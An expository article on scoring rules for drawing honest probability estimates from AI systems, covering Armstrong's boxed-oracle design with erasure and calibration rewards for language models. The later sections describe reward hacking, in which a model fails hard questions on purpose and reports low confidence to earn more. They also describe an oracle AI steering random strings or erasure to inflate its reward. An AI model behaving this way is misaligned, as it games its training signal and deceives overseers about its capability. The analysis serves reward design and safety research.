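# Eliciting several truthful estimates from one AI output with separable scoring rules

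## What a scoring rule is and how it rewards one honest estimate

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. Meteorologists devised the first ones to grade weather forecasts, and economists later adopted them to find out what people believe. AI developers now use them to train language models to attach a confidence level to an answer.

Suppose a shipping firm asks an AI system for three probabilities in one message: that a storm will close the port on Friday, that a certain ship will dock by Sunday, and that customs will clear its cargo within a week. Ten days later the firm knows all three outcomes, and it can give the AI a reward that depends on them and on the probabilities the AI stated. The firm wants a reward under which the AI does best by stating its actual estimates. The usual method is to score each probability separately and add up the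 scores. This method relies on a result about scoring a single probability, so this section starts with the storm alone.

It is easy to choose a bad reward even for a single number. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described how weather forecasters start "hedging" under a poor grading system, because it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would score than to work out the weather. He wanted a system that gave forecasters no reason to report anything except what they thought.

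### Proper and strictly proper rules

The *report*, q, is the number the AI states. The *outcome*, u, is the fact that the firm learns later: 1 if the storm closes the port, 0 if it does not. A scoring rule S(q, u) turns the two into a reward. The AI does not know u when it picks q, so it can only compare reports by their *expected score*, which is the average of the two possible scores, weighted by how likely the AI thinks each outcome is. If the AI puts the probability of the storm at Q, the expected score of the report q is

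Q × S(q, 1) + (1 − Q) × S(q, 0).

A rule is *proper* if, for every Q, the report q = Q has an expected score at least as high as any other report. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define both terms this way for whole probability distributions as well as for single numbers. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of the idea to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

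Many sensible-looking rules don't make honesty the AI's best strategy. Suppose the AI reports a probability q that a storm will come, and its score is the probability it gave to what actually happened, which is q if the storm comes and 1 − q if it doesn't. If the AI believes the chance of a storm is 0.7, its expected score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which increases with q. The AI therefore expects a higher score from claiming to be certain of a storm (0.70) than from honestly reporting 0.7 (0.58).

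Rules that are proper but not strictly proper are also not much use for getting at the truth. A rule that gives the same score whatever the AI says is proper, since no report beats the honest one, but the online guide *Prediction scores* calls it useless. Gneiting and Raftery give a less trivial example, the zero-one rule, which gives a score of 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens. An AI with Q = 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 from any report above 0.5, so it has no reason to prefer reporting 0.7 to reporting 0.51 or 0.99.

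All of this assumes that the AI is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares about its average score and not about how much its scores vary. A risk-averse agent needs different rewards for honesty to be its best policy, and *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) works out what those rewards should be.

### The Brier and logarithmic rules

For a single yes-or-no event, the *Brier score* is (q − u)², the squared difference between the report q and the outcome u. Lower scores are better, so the corresponding reward is −(q − u)². The *logarithmic rule* gives a reward of ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. Both rules are strictly proper. Authors differ over the sign, and some treat every score as a penalty. Frongillo and Waggoner, in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, point out that a scoring rule with its sign flipped is the same as a loss function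 in machine learning, which ordinary training minimizes.

Brier's own formula adds up the squared differences for every class of weather. With two classes, rain and no rain, it equals 2(q − u)² and runs from 0 to 2. He tried it on ten actual forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill who wrote 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. Writing 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44, and ruling out rain every time because dry weather was more common would have scored 0.60. A forecaster who knows only that it rains three times in ten therefore gets the best score by writing 0.3.

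The two rules penalize confident mistakes differently. The lowest possible reward under the Brier rule is −1, but under the logarithmic rule, an AI that reports 1 for a storm that never comes receives minus infinity. If the AI that believes 0.7 reports 0.99 instead, its expected reward falls by about 0.08 under the Brier rule and about 0.78 under the logarithmic rule. These numbers are not strictly comparable because the rules have different scales, but the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the report approaches 1, while the Brier penalty remains bounded.

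### Why the best report is the AI's own estimate

A third formula is easier to work with than either of these, and it turns out to be the Brier rule in light disguise:

f(q, u) = −q² + 2qu.

Let Q now stand for the AI's expectation of u. For a yes-or-no event that is just the probability of the event, because u is 1 with probability Q and 0 otherwise. The AI chooses q, so q is not uncertain. Only u is, and it appears once, multiplied by 2q. The expected reward is therefore

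−q² + 2qQ.

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to q is −2q + 2Q, which is zero only when q = Q. The second derivative is −2, so this point is a maximum. The same result follows without calculus if we rewrite the expected reward as Q² − (q − Q)². The AI's report q does not affect the first term, and the second term is a penalty that is zero only when the report equals the estimate Q.

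With Q = 0.7 the numbers look like this:

| Report q | Reward if the storm comes | Reward if it does not | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If the storm comes, an exaggerated report of 0.9 scores 0.99, while an honest report of 0.7 scores only 0.91. If the storm stays away, which the AI expects three times in ten, the exaggerated report brings a penalty of 0.81 and the honest one a penalty of 0.49. On average, exaggerating lowers the AI's expected score by 0.04, the square of the 0.2 by which it overstated. Because the loss is squared, small departures from the truth lower the expected score very little. Rounding 0.7 up to 0.71 lowers it by 0.0001.

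The derivation also holds when u takes values other than 0 and 1. If u is the fraction of the cargo that arrives undamaged, the AI's best report is the fraction it expects. Frongillo, Chen and Kash (2014) use the same formula, written 2rx − r², in *Elicitation for Aggregation* and describe it as a form of the Brier score that elicits a mean.

### The honest value

When the AI reports q = Q, the penalty disappears and its expected reward is Q². The expected score of an honest report, as a function of what the AI believes, is the rule's *honest value*. Under f, it is 0.49 when the AI believes 0.7 and 0.01 when it believes 0.1. Gneiting and Raftery call it the expected score function or the generalized entropy. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) write it as E(c, c), the expected reward of a language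 model that states confidence c and is right with probability c. They call the loss from stating any other number the miscalibration penalty.

Two rules can have the same penalty and different honest values. Expand the Brier reward:

−(q − u)² = −q² + 2qu − u².

This is f minus u², and u² depends only on the outcome. As long as the report cannot change the outcome, the extra term lowers the expected reward of every report by the same amount, so the best report stays the same. Waghmare and Ziegel call such additions "inconsequential", which is true for the choice of report, but the honest value does change. For a yes-or-no event, u² equals u, so the expected reward drops by Q and the honest value becomes Q² − Q, or −Q(1 − Q). An AI that believes 0.7 now expects −0.21 from an honest report instead of 0.49. It expects −0.25 from reporting 0.9, which is still 0.04 worse.

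The two honest values also vary differently with Q. Q² rises as the event becomes more likely, while −Q(1 − Q) is zero at Q = 0 and Q = 1 and lowest at Q = 1/2. An AI under the plain Brier rule therefore expects the same score whether it is sure of a storm or sure of a calm day. This difference matters only when the AI has some choice over what the rule scores, for instance when the event is "my answer is correct" and the AI also picks the answer.

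*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) already uses the extra term in training. It gave a language model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence q. If u is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, the reward is u − (q − u)², which simplifies to −q² + 2qu because u² = u. This is the formula f again, with honest value Q².

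The honest value can also be used to build scoring rules. For a fixed report, the expected score plotted against Q is a straight line. For the report 0.9 under f, the line is −0.81 + 1.8Q. It touches the curve Q² at Q = 0.9 and lies below it everywhere else (at Q = 0.7 the line is at 0.45 and the curve is at 0.49). Every other report has a line that touches the curve at a different point. Gneiting and Raftery prove a general version of this result, which goes back to McCarthy and the statistician Leonard Savage. Leaving aside some technical conditions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when its honest value is a strictly convex function, meaning that the curve bends upwards everywhere, and the line for each report is a tangent to it. A designer can therefore start from any smooth, strictly convex curve G, with slope G′, and set the score to G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the event happens and G(q)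 − qG′(q) if it does not. Starting from G(q) = q² gives 2q − q² and −q², the two values of f.

### Honest reports that are wrong

A report is "honest" here if it matches the AI's own estimate, even if that estimate is poor. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, made the same distinction in meteorology. He separated a forecast's consistency, which is how well it matches the forecaster's judgment, from its quality, which is how well it matches the weather.

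Suppose storms of this kind close the port two times in ten, but the AI believes the probability is 0.7 and reports 0.7. It expects an average score of 0.49. Over many such weeks it will average −0.49 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.2, or −0.21. A report of 0.2 would have averaged 0.04, but the AI had no reason to make it, because by its own estimate that report would average only 0.24. A proper rule gives an ignorant forecaster a lower average score without telling it beforehand what the right number was.

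Brier's paper reports a series of 85 actual rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained only half the time. Their *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, was poor, but they may still have written down what they thought. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without reporting honestly, for example by writing the long-run average every day despite being able to tell wet days from dry ones.

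Damani and colleagues argue that a language model's stated confidence should express the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information or computation. Once the model has written its answer to an arithmetic problem, the answer is either right or wrong, so in that sense its probability of being right is 0 or 1, but such a predictor can still be uncertain which it is.

To use a scoring rule in training, developers have the model produce an answer and a confidence, check the answer, compute the score, and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Because the score depends on whether the answer is correct, training pushes the stated confidence towards how often the model is right, but it doesn't necessarily teach the model to maximise the score perfectly. Damani and colleagues measured the remaining mismatch as *expected calibration error*, the average gap between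 stated confidence and actual accuracy, with answers grouped by confidence. After training on a set of factual questions, their model had an error of 0.03 on questions of the same kind and 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks.

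## Theory: several estimates in one message

The shipping firm wants three probabilities in one message, and it can reward the AI with the sum of three scores. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, addressed a harder version of this problem in his blog series *True answers from AI*. The series describes a reward for getting four related numbers from an AI at once, including a conditional expectation, which is what the AI expects if some event happens. The reward is a *separable scoring rule*, a sum of terms that each depend on one reported number and its own outcome. The proof that the AI maximizes its expected reward by reporting all four numbers truthfully takes a few lines and works for any number of questions.

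### Armstrong's design

Armstrong assumes a "boxed" AI, which can affect the world only by sending a message. This is still dangerous, because people act on the message and the AI might choose its numbers to influence them. He therefore adds *erasure*, a random event E that has a small probability and destroys the message before anyone reads it. The AI earns a reward only if erasure happens.

Suppose the probability of erasure is 1 in 100. The AI writes its message, and a random device then determines whether the firm reads it. Ninety-nine times in a hundred, the firm does, and the AI gets zero whatever it wrote. Otherwise, nobody reads the message, and an automated system records the numbers, waits for the outcomes, and rewards the AI according to the scoring rule. An AI that wants a high reward can ignore the cases in which people read its message. It therefore gives its best estimates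 for the case in which nobody does, and the firm nearly always sees them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke later added two practical rules in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). The firm should ask only questions that the automated system can settle after an erasure. If the firm asks whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even though nobody has seen the AI's answer, because otherwise the answer can't be scored. The firm must also not put the same question to a second AI after an erasure. The first AI could foresee this, and it would then estimate the outcome in a world where people read the second AI's answer.

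Armstrong's earlier post, *Trustworthy answers via indifference*, also used erasure, but the AI gave only a single yes-or-no answer about whether some event would raise the expected value of a quantity by more than a fixed amount c. To find the size of the effect, the firm would have to ask repeatedly with different values of c. With a scoring rule, the AI can state the number directly.

The last ingredient is a second random process, separate from erasure, which produces a string Y. The firm could use Y to pick an action. For example, two random bits could choose among four shipping routes, with y = 10 standing for the northern route and coming up with probability 0.25. Let u be the fraction of the cargo that arrives undamaged. The firm can then use the AI's estimate of u given Y = 10 to judge how well it can expect to do on the northern route. Because the bits are random, the estimate isn't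 skewed by whatever would normally make the firm choose that route, such as a forecast of calm seas.

### The four numbers and their reward

The AI's message contains four numbers about u and one particular string y:

- a, its estimate of E(u), the expected value of u;
- b, its estimate of E(u and Y = y), the expected value of u if u counts as zero whenever Y is some other string;
- p, its estimate of P(Y = y), the probability of the string;
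- c, its estimate of E(u given Y = y), the expected value of u if the string comes up.

Let v be 1 if Y = y and 0 otherwise, and let e be 1 if erasure happens and 0 otherwise. With the formula f(q, u) = −q² + 2qu from the single-number case, Armstrong's reward is

e × [f(a, u) + f(b, uv) + f(p, v) + v × f(c, u)].

The first three terms are ordinary scores, each comparing one report with one outcome: u, the product uv, and v. The last term is a score multiplied by v, so it is zero whatever the AI reports for c unless the string comes up. The AI therefore picks c for the case in which Y = y, just as it picks the whole message for the case in which erasure happens. Armstrong's slides *AI safety* apply this method to any condition X. Multiplying the score by a marker that is 1 when X holds makes the best report the expectation given X.

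Moving v from inside f to outside it changes the best report substantially. With the numbers used below, the best report is 0.2 for b in the term f(b, uv) and 0.8 for c in the term v × f(c, u).

### Why the sum keeps each number honest

Take any number of reports q₁, …, qₙ with outcomes u₁, …, uₙ. Let each term have a weight wᵢ, which is either a fixed positive number or a marker like v that switches the term on and off. The total score is

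w₁f(q₁, u₁) + … + wₙf(qₙ, uₙ).

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Mathematicians call this linearity of expectation, and it holds however the outcomes are related to one another. The AI's expected total is therefore

E[w₁f(q₁, u₁)] + … + E[wₙf(qₙ, uₙ)].

Each report appears in exactly one of these expectations. If the AI changes q₁, only the first expectation changes. The AI can therefore maximise the total by maximising each expectation separately.

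What remains is the single-number problem with a weight attached. Let rᵢ stand for E(wᵢuᵢ)/E(wᵢ). If the weight is a fixed number, rᵢ is just the expected outcome. If the weight is an on-off marker, rᵢ is the expected outcome given that the marker is on. The rearrangement that worked for one report now gives

E[wᵢf(qᵢ, uᵢ)] = E(wᵢ) × [rᵢ² − (qᵢ − rᵢ)²].

If E(wᵢ) > 0, this is largest only when qᵢ = rᵢ. Exaggerating one number also never raises the score on another, so the AI can raise its expected total by correcting any false number in a message and leaving the rest alone.

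Each term can use any strictly proper scoring rule f, so a designer could use the Brier rule for one question and the logarithmic rule for the next. Armstrong and O'Rourke write the sum for m questions with a general proper rule and multiply the whole sum by the indicator of a single erasure event E. If erasure is independent of everything else, this multiplies the expected total of every possible message by the same P(E), so the same message remains best.

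### A worked example

Suppose the AI believes that E(u) = 0.6, P(Y = y) = 0.25 and E(u given Y = y) = 0.8. It follows that E(u and Y = y) is 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2. An honest message reads 0.6, 0.2, 0.25, 0.8, and before multiplying by the probability of erasure the AI expects the following:

| Quantity | Honest report | Expected score of the honest report | Cost of misstating it by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
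| E(u) | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| E(u and Y = y) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| P(Y = y) | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.01 |
| E(u given Y = y) | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.0025 |

The honest total is 0.6225. With erasure at 1 in 100, the AI's expected reward is about 0.0062.

The AI has a weaker incentive to report the conditional estimate truthfully than the other three. If it writes 0.9 instead of 0.8, it loses 0.01 when the northern route comes up and nothing when it doesn't. The route comes up a quarter of the time, so the expected loss is 0.0025.

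The firm can also calculate the conditional estimate by dividing b by p, which here gives 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. Armstrong notes that the honest c equals this ratio. If c differs noticeably from it, the AI has made a mistake or one of the assumptions has failed.

### Correlated outcomes and interacting scores

In his summary post, Armstrong writes that the messages and rewards in the series are "independent", so a designer can join several messages into a longer one and add up the rewards. The scores are independent in this sense, but the outcomes need not be. In the four-part message, u appears in three of the four terms, and so does v. The outcomes in the example are also correlated, since the AI expects more undamaged cargo on the northern route than overall. The proof still holds because linearity of expectation doesn't require independence.

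In the storm and ship example, the AI believes that the storm has probability 0.7 and that the ship has a 0.3 chance of docking by Sunday. The two events may be unrelated, or the ship may dock exactly when there is no storm. Under f, honest reports have an expected total of 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 in both cases. The connection between the events affects only how much the total varies. If they are unrelated, the total ranges from −0.58 to 1.42. In the second case, it is 0.82 with a storm and 0.02 without one. An AI that maximises its average score has no reason to care about this difference.

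If one term of the reward depends on two reports, the AI may earn more by misreporting its beliefs. Suppose the firm asks about two sister ships, and the AI believes that one has a 0.7 chance of docking by Sunday and the other a 0.3 chance. The firm thinks sister ships should get similar forecasts, so it subtracts the squared difference between the two reports from the total score. Honest reports now earn 0.58 − 0.16 = 0.42 on average. The AI does best by reporting about 0.57 and 0.43, which earns about 0.53. Neither report matches what the AI believes, and this would be true even if the two ships' arrivals were statistically independent.

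Some such terms are harmless. The firm could safely subtract (b − pc)², a penalty for failing the built-in check on the four-part message. An AI whose beliefs are *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, incurs no penalty when it is honest, so honesty remains its best strategy. The penalty on the sister ships, by contrast, distorts the reports because the AI's honest estimates are far apart.

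### A checklist of conditions

The argument for honesty goes through if all of the following hold.

1. **One report per term.** No part of the reward may combine two reports, unless the designer can show, as with the coherence penalty, that the honest message still comes out best.

2. **Reports free to vary separately.** The AI must be able to change any number without changing another. If the firm provides only one box for both sister ships, the AI's best entry is 0.5, which is its estimate for neither. A restriction does no harm if the honest message still satisfies it, for instance when a program fills in c by computing b/p.

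3. **No report affects any outcome, or whether a term counts.** The proof treats u, v and the weights as facts that the AI cannot change by choosing its numbers. If a published estimate changes the amount of undamaged cargo, or makes the firm more likely to take the northern route, the AI also has to consider which outcomes are easiest to score well on.

4. **The AI maximises the expected sum.** An AI that dislikes risk, or that competes for a prize for the highest total, may do better with other reports.

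5. **Erasure is independent of reports and outcomes.** Otherwise the AI may report honestly about an unusual set of circumstances, or choose its numbers to make erasure more likely.

6. **No weight is negligible.** A term with a weight of zero gives the AI no reason to prefer one report to another. A very small weight is enough for the proof but may be too small to matter in practice.

The fourth condition describes an ideal agent, but a system that only learns to predict may not need to be one. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether a simple sequence predictor could replace the reward-maximiser. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) answered that it could, and that the AI would still predict what happens if nobody reads its predictions.

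Erasure is easy to get wrong because its probability can depend on the event being estimated. Suppose power failures erase messages and are twice as likely in a storm. The AI believes that the storm has probability 0.7, but it gets a reward only after a power failure, which is itself evidence of a storm. Given erasure, the probability of the storm is (2 × 0.7)/(2 × 0.7 + 0.3), or about 0.82. The AI will report this instead of 0.7, because doing so gains it about 0.015 in each erased case. Its report is an honest estimate of the probability of a storm given a power failure, but the firm wanted the probability of a storm on Friday, whether or not the power fails.

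Armstrong discusses this problem in *JFK was not assassinated*, a 2016 post about agents with a false belief that no evidence can change. He wants the AI to act as though nobody will read its message, without concluding that anything else about the past or present is odd. He therefore suggests triggering erasure with a noisy wire, a quantum event or a chaotic process. The process need not be truly random as long as the AI can't predict it. The design fails if the AI can trace erasure back to some earlier difference in the world.

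An erasure process that depends on the numbers in the message is worse. A faulty filter might erase a message twice as often if it contains a number of 0.9 or more. In the worked example, the AI could then raise c from 0.8 to 0.9. This would lower its total after an erasure from 0.6225 to 0.62 but raise its chance of getting that total from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, so its expected reward would almost double.

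### Weak incentives for rare events

With two random bits choosing among four routes, misstating the conditional estimate by 0.1 lost the AI 0.0025. If ten random bits choose among 1,024 detailed shipping plans, the same error about any one plan loses it about 0.00001. The AI also gets feedback on c less often. With erasure at 1 in 100, its estimate for a particular plan is scored about once in 100,000 messages. A perfect maximiser would still report the truth, but a system that learns from its rewards would get very little feedback on these estimates.

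Dividing b by p gives the AI a weaker incentive to be accurate than asking for c directly. If a plan has probability 1/1,024, an error of about 0.0001 in b shifts the ratio by 0.1 but lowers the AI's expected score by only about 0.00000001. Asking for c directly makes the penalty for that 0.1 error roughly a thousand times larger. In general, if the string has probability P, asking directly makes the penalty for a given error in the conditional estimate 1/P times as large.

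A different scoring rule can help with the probability p. If the AI believes that an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance and reports 2 in 1,000, it loses 0.000001 under f but about 0.0003 under the logarithmic rule, which is much more sensitive to proportional errors in small probabilities. The logarithmic rule doesn't solve the problem with c, because the score for c still counts only when the string comes up.

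A designer who knows the probability of the string can make up for its rarity by multiplying the conditional term by 1/P. For the northern route this factor is 4, and misstating c by 0.1 then lowers the expected reward by 0.01, the same as for the other numbers. The factor is fixed, so the proof still applies, although feedback on c remains just as rare. Dividing by the AI's reported p instead would be a serious mistake, because p would then appear in two terms and the AI could inflate its reward for c by claiming that the route is very unlikely. An honest p of 0.25 would earn 0.0625 on its own term and 0.64 on the conditional term, while a false p of 0.01 would earn about 0.005 and 16.

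Armstrong's summary post ends with a warning about "issues with very low probabilities", which he discusses in an intermediate *True answers from AI* post on what he calls "miraculous" hypotheses. No system is perfectly isolated, so there might be some way of influencing Y that the designers have overlooked. For the problem to arise, the AI only has to think that such a method might exist, even if it doesn't know of one.

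This hardly matters for a common string, but for a rare one it can dominate the estimate. A particular string of 20 random bits comes up about once in a million draws. Suppose the AI also thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that something is steering Y towards that string. If the string comes up, steering is about as likely an explanation as luck. The AI might expect 80 percent of the cargo to arrive undamaged if the plan came up by luck, and 10 percent if it came up by steering. Its honest conditional estimate would then be about 44 percent, and the firm would learn little about the plan from it. With 40 bits, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the steering case.

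If the AI believed it could steer Y, it would have a strong motive to try. In the worked example, an AI that could guarantee the northern route, and so an expected 80 percent of the cargo, would raise its total after an erasure from 0.6225 to 2.92. Most of the gain would come from the terms involving v, which are larger when the string is certain to come up.

Armstrong suggests a way to detect such suspicions, using a message in which the AI also picks y. The firm asks for the most and least probable strings and their probabilities. If the bits are fair, all strings are equally likely, so a significant difference between the two probabilities means something has gone wrong. Under f, however, the AI has little incentive to reveal a suspicion when the probabilities are small. For a 20-bit string, an AI that believes the probability is two in a million but reports one in a million loses only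 a millionth of a millionth of a point. The incentive is much stronger for short strings. With two bits, an AI that believes 0.30 but reports 0.25 loses 0.0025 points.

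## Theory: when the AI chooses the answer it is scored on

In Armstrong's four-number message, the firm decides what each number is about and the AI only fills in the numbers. Often the AI also has to supply an answer, and its choice of answer determines which outcome its number is scored against. Suppose a ship changes course in bad weather, and the firm asks which port it will reach first and how likely the AI's answer is to be right. The AI gives Rotterdam a probability of 0.6, Antwerp 0.3 and Hamburg 0.1. If it names Antwerp, the firm will score its number against whether the ship reaches Antwerp first.

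Under a strictly proper rule, the AI still does best by reporting its true probability for whichever port it names. Its expected reward is then the honest value of that probability, so it will name the port with the highest honest value. The firm therefore learns which port the AI considers most likely only if that port has the highest honest value.

### Squared error and the sure mistake

Armstrong encountered this problem in an exchange with Paul Christiano about the formula f(q, u) = −q² + 2qu. Christiano pointed out that developers usually train a system to predict by minimizing squared error, and asked why the reward couldn't be −(q − u)². Armstrong conceded that this reward leads to the same report, since a boxed AI can't affect the extra u² term. But he objected that the two rewards lead to different behavior once the AI can choose something besides q.

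Under f, the honest value is Q², so the AI looks for the answer with the highest expectation. Under squared error, the honest value is minus the variance of u, which is −p(1 − p) for an answer with probability p of being right, so the AI looks for the answer whose u is most predictable. The table adds Madrid, which has no seaport, to the three real candidates.

| Answer | Probability of being right | Honest value under f | Honest value under squared error |
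|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| Antwerp | 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| Hamburg | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Madrid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An AI scored with f answers Rotterdam and reports 0.6. An AI scored with squared error answers Madrid and reports 0, which is honest, but the answer is useless. If the firm accepts only real candidates, the AI answers Hamburg, the least likely of the three. An answer that is certain to be right would also score 0, so squared error gives the AI no reason to prefer it to one that is certain to be wrong.

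Letting the AI choose the answer it is scored on does little harm when it must choose between yes and no. An AI that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 expects a score of −0.21 from either "yes, 0.7" or "no, 0.3", and the firm learns the same thing from both. Problems arise when there are three or more possible answers, or when the AI can write nonsense.

Christiano had also asked for something more ambitious than a predictor, namely an agent that chooses an action to maximize some quantity and honestly reports how much of it to expect. The formula f does both jobs, because Q² increases with Q as long as Q isn't negative. (If the AI can influence u itself, f also gives it a reason to push u up, while squared error gives it a reason to make u predictable.)

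### Armstrong's questions about the best and worst strings

Armstrong needed this property because the AI picks a string in some of his messages. Let u be the undamaged fraction of the cargo, and let v_y be 1 if the random string Y equals y and 0 otherwise. To find the string y with the highest E(uv_y), he has the AI choose both y and q and rewards it with f(q, uv_y). The expected reward for an honest q is the square of E(uv_y), so the AI names the string with the highest E(uv_y).

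For the lowest, *True answers from AI* uses f(q, (1 − u)v_y). This formula contains an error, although it looks like the natural mirror image. Suppose the strings stand for three shipping routes, and the random device picks them with unequal probabilities.

| Route | P(Y = y) | E(u given Y = y) | E(uv_y) | E((1 − u)v_y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Central | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
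| Eastern | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The central route has the lowest E(uv_y), at 0.05. The AI instead looks for the highest value in the last column, so it names the western route and reports 0.30. The western route is tied for the highest E(uv_y).

The mistake comes from multiplying the 1 by v_y. E((1 − u)v_y) equals P(Y = y) − E(uv_y), so a string gets credit just for being likely. If all the strings were equally likely, they would all get the same credit and the AI would pick the right one, but Armstrong didn't want to rely on that assumption.

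Scoring the AI with f(q, 1 − uv_y) fixes the problem. The honest values are then 0.64 for the western and eastern routes and about 0.90 for the central one, so the AI names the central route and reports 0.95. The firm subtracts this from 1 to get 0.05. Armstrong already uses the correct form, f(q, 1 − v_y), when he asks for the least probable string.

Even the corrected answer isn't very useful to the firm. The central route comes out lowest mainly because the device rarely picks it. When it does, the cargo fares as well as on the eastern route and better than on the western one. The firm would rather know which route has the highest or lowest E(u given Y = y).

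Moving v_y outside f makes the AI report this conditional expectation, as before. Call it Q. The honest value is now P(Y = y) × Q², so the AI still favors likely routes over good ones. Armstrong's remedy is to replace f with a rule that has an adjustable power r greater than 1:

f_r(q, u) = −(r − 1)qʳ + r qʳ⁻¹u.

With r = 2 this is f. The slope of its expected value with respect to q is r(r − 1)qʳ⁻²(Q − q), which is positive below Q and negative above it, so the expected value is still highest when the AI honestly reports q = Q. That highest value is Qʳ, or P(Y = y) × Qʳ once v_y is included. As r grows, differences in Q count for more and differences in P(Y = y) count for relatively less.

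One string might have P = 0.01 and Q = 0.9, and another P = 0.5 and Q = 0.6. With r = 2, the AI's expected score is 0.0081 for the first and 0.18 for the second, so it names the second, which is worse. The first string is 50 times less likely and its Q is 1.5 times as high, so its expected score is higher only when 1.5ʳ is more than 50. Since 1.5ʳ is about 38 at r = 9 and about 58 at r = 10, a designer would need r to be at least 10.

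If the better string had a Q of 0.61 instead of 0.9, r would have to be at least 237, and the AI would be choosing between expected rewards of around 10⁻⁵³. Armstrong admits that the designer can't know the right r in advance, since it depends on the estimates the firm is asking for, and suggests it might be possible to define a limiting reward for infinite r. If the firm knows the probabilities, an easier way is to divide each string's score by P(Y = y), which leaves an honest value of Q² even at r = 2.

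### Adding a reward for being right

A language model that answers a question and states its confidence makes the same two choices. Damani and colleagues train such models using *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, or RLCR. As the section on single estimates showed, its reward of correctness minus the Brier score equals f(q, u), because u² equals u when u is 0 or 1. The reward for being right adds back the u² that squared error subtracts, so a model under RLCR should name Rotterdam instead of Madrid.

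The main theorem in Damani and colleagues has two parts. Suppose each possible answer y is right with probability p_y. First, for any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p_y. Second, when confidence is set this way, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Both parts follow from the identity, because the expected reward is p_y² − (q − p_y)².

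The identity fails if the grader gives partial credit. Suppose the firm awards half a point for naming the right country. The AI can give one answer that is certain to earn half a point, or another that has a 0.6 chance of earning a full point and otherwise earns nothing. The second answer has the higher expected mark. Under f, the AI prefers the second answer, with an expected score of 0.36 against 0.25. Under correctness minus squared error, it prefers the first, with an expected score of 0.5 against 0.36, because it can predict the half-point mark exactly. A designer who wants to give partial credit should use f directly.

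The honest value p² also gives the AI little reason to improve a poor guess. Raising the probability of being right from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to its expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A plain reward for correctness would add 0.1 in both cases.

### When a deliberate mistake pays

Tan and colleagues use the term *confidence reward hacking* for what happens in the Madrid example, where an AI answers wrongly on purpose because a sure mistake with low stated confidence earns more than an honest attempt. A reward for being right doesn't always prevent it. If a developer wants better calibration and gives the Brier term a weight k, the reward becomes u − k(q − u)² and the honest value becomes

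p − kp(1 − p).

At k = 2 this is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 1/2. A deliberate mistake with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. The AI would still name Rotterdam, with an expected reward of 0.12. If its best guess had only a 0.4 chance of being right, its expected reward would be −0.08, and it would do better by answering Madrid. In general, for k above 1, a deliberate mistake beats any answer whose probability of being right is below 1 − 1/k. At k = 4, the AI has to be more than 75 percent sure of its best guess to do better by giving it than by making a deliberate mistake.

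The AI could also sabotage itself part of the time. Tan and colleagues note that an AI that can be right with probability c can lower this to any smaller p by sometimes answering with gibberish, and then honestly report p. But the honest value of a proper rule is convex in p, so the AI always does best at one of the two ends, either by trying its hardest (p = c) or by making sure it fails (p = 0).

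A developer could easily miss this, because the AI answers easy questions normally and fails only the hard ones, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated on the questions it fails. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy might even rise during training while this happens. Both research teams saw models learn to fail on purpose under some rewards.

The logarithmic rule is worse in this respect. With a reward for being right, it pays 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and its honest value is

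p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

For Rotterdam, this is about −0.07, so the AI has an incentive to answer Madrid. Tan and colleagues calculate that the AI gains from a deliberate mistake whenever the best answer's chance of being right is below about 0.648.

Giving the logarithmic term a smaller weight k lowers this threshold but never removes it. A right answer then scores 1 + k ln q, which falls without limit as q approaches 0. An AI whose answer is very unlikely to be right has to state a very low confidence, and it receives a huge penalty if the answer turns out to be right. It can avoid this risk by choosing an answer it knows is wrong. With k at about 0.19, the threshold is about 1.3 percent.

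Damani and colleagues prove a condition that covers both rules. Let λ be the reward for being right, and let S(q, u) be a proper scoring rule written as a penalty. The AI always has a reason to prefer the likelier answer exactly when

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

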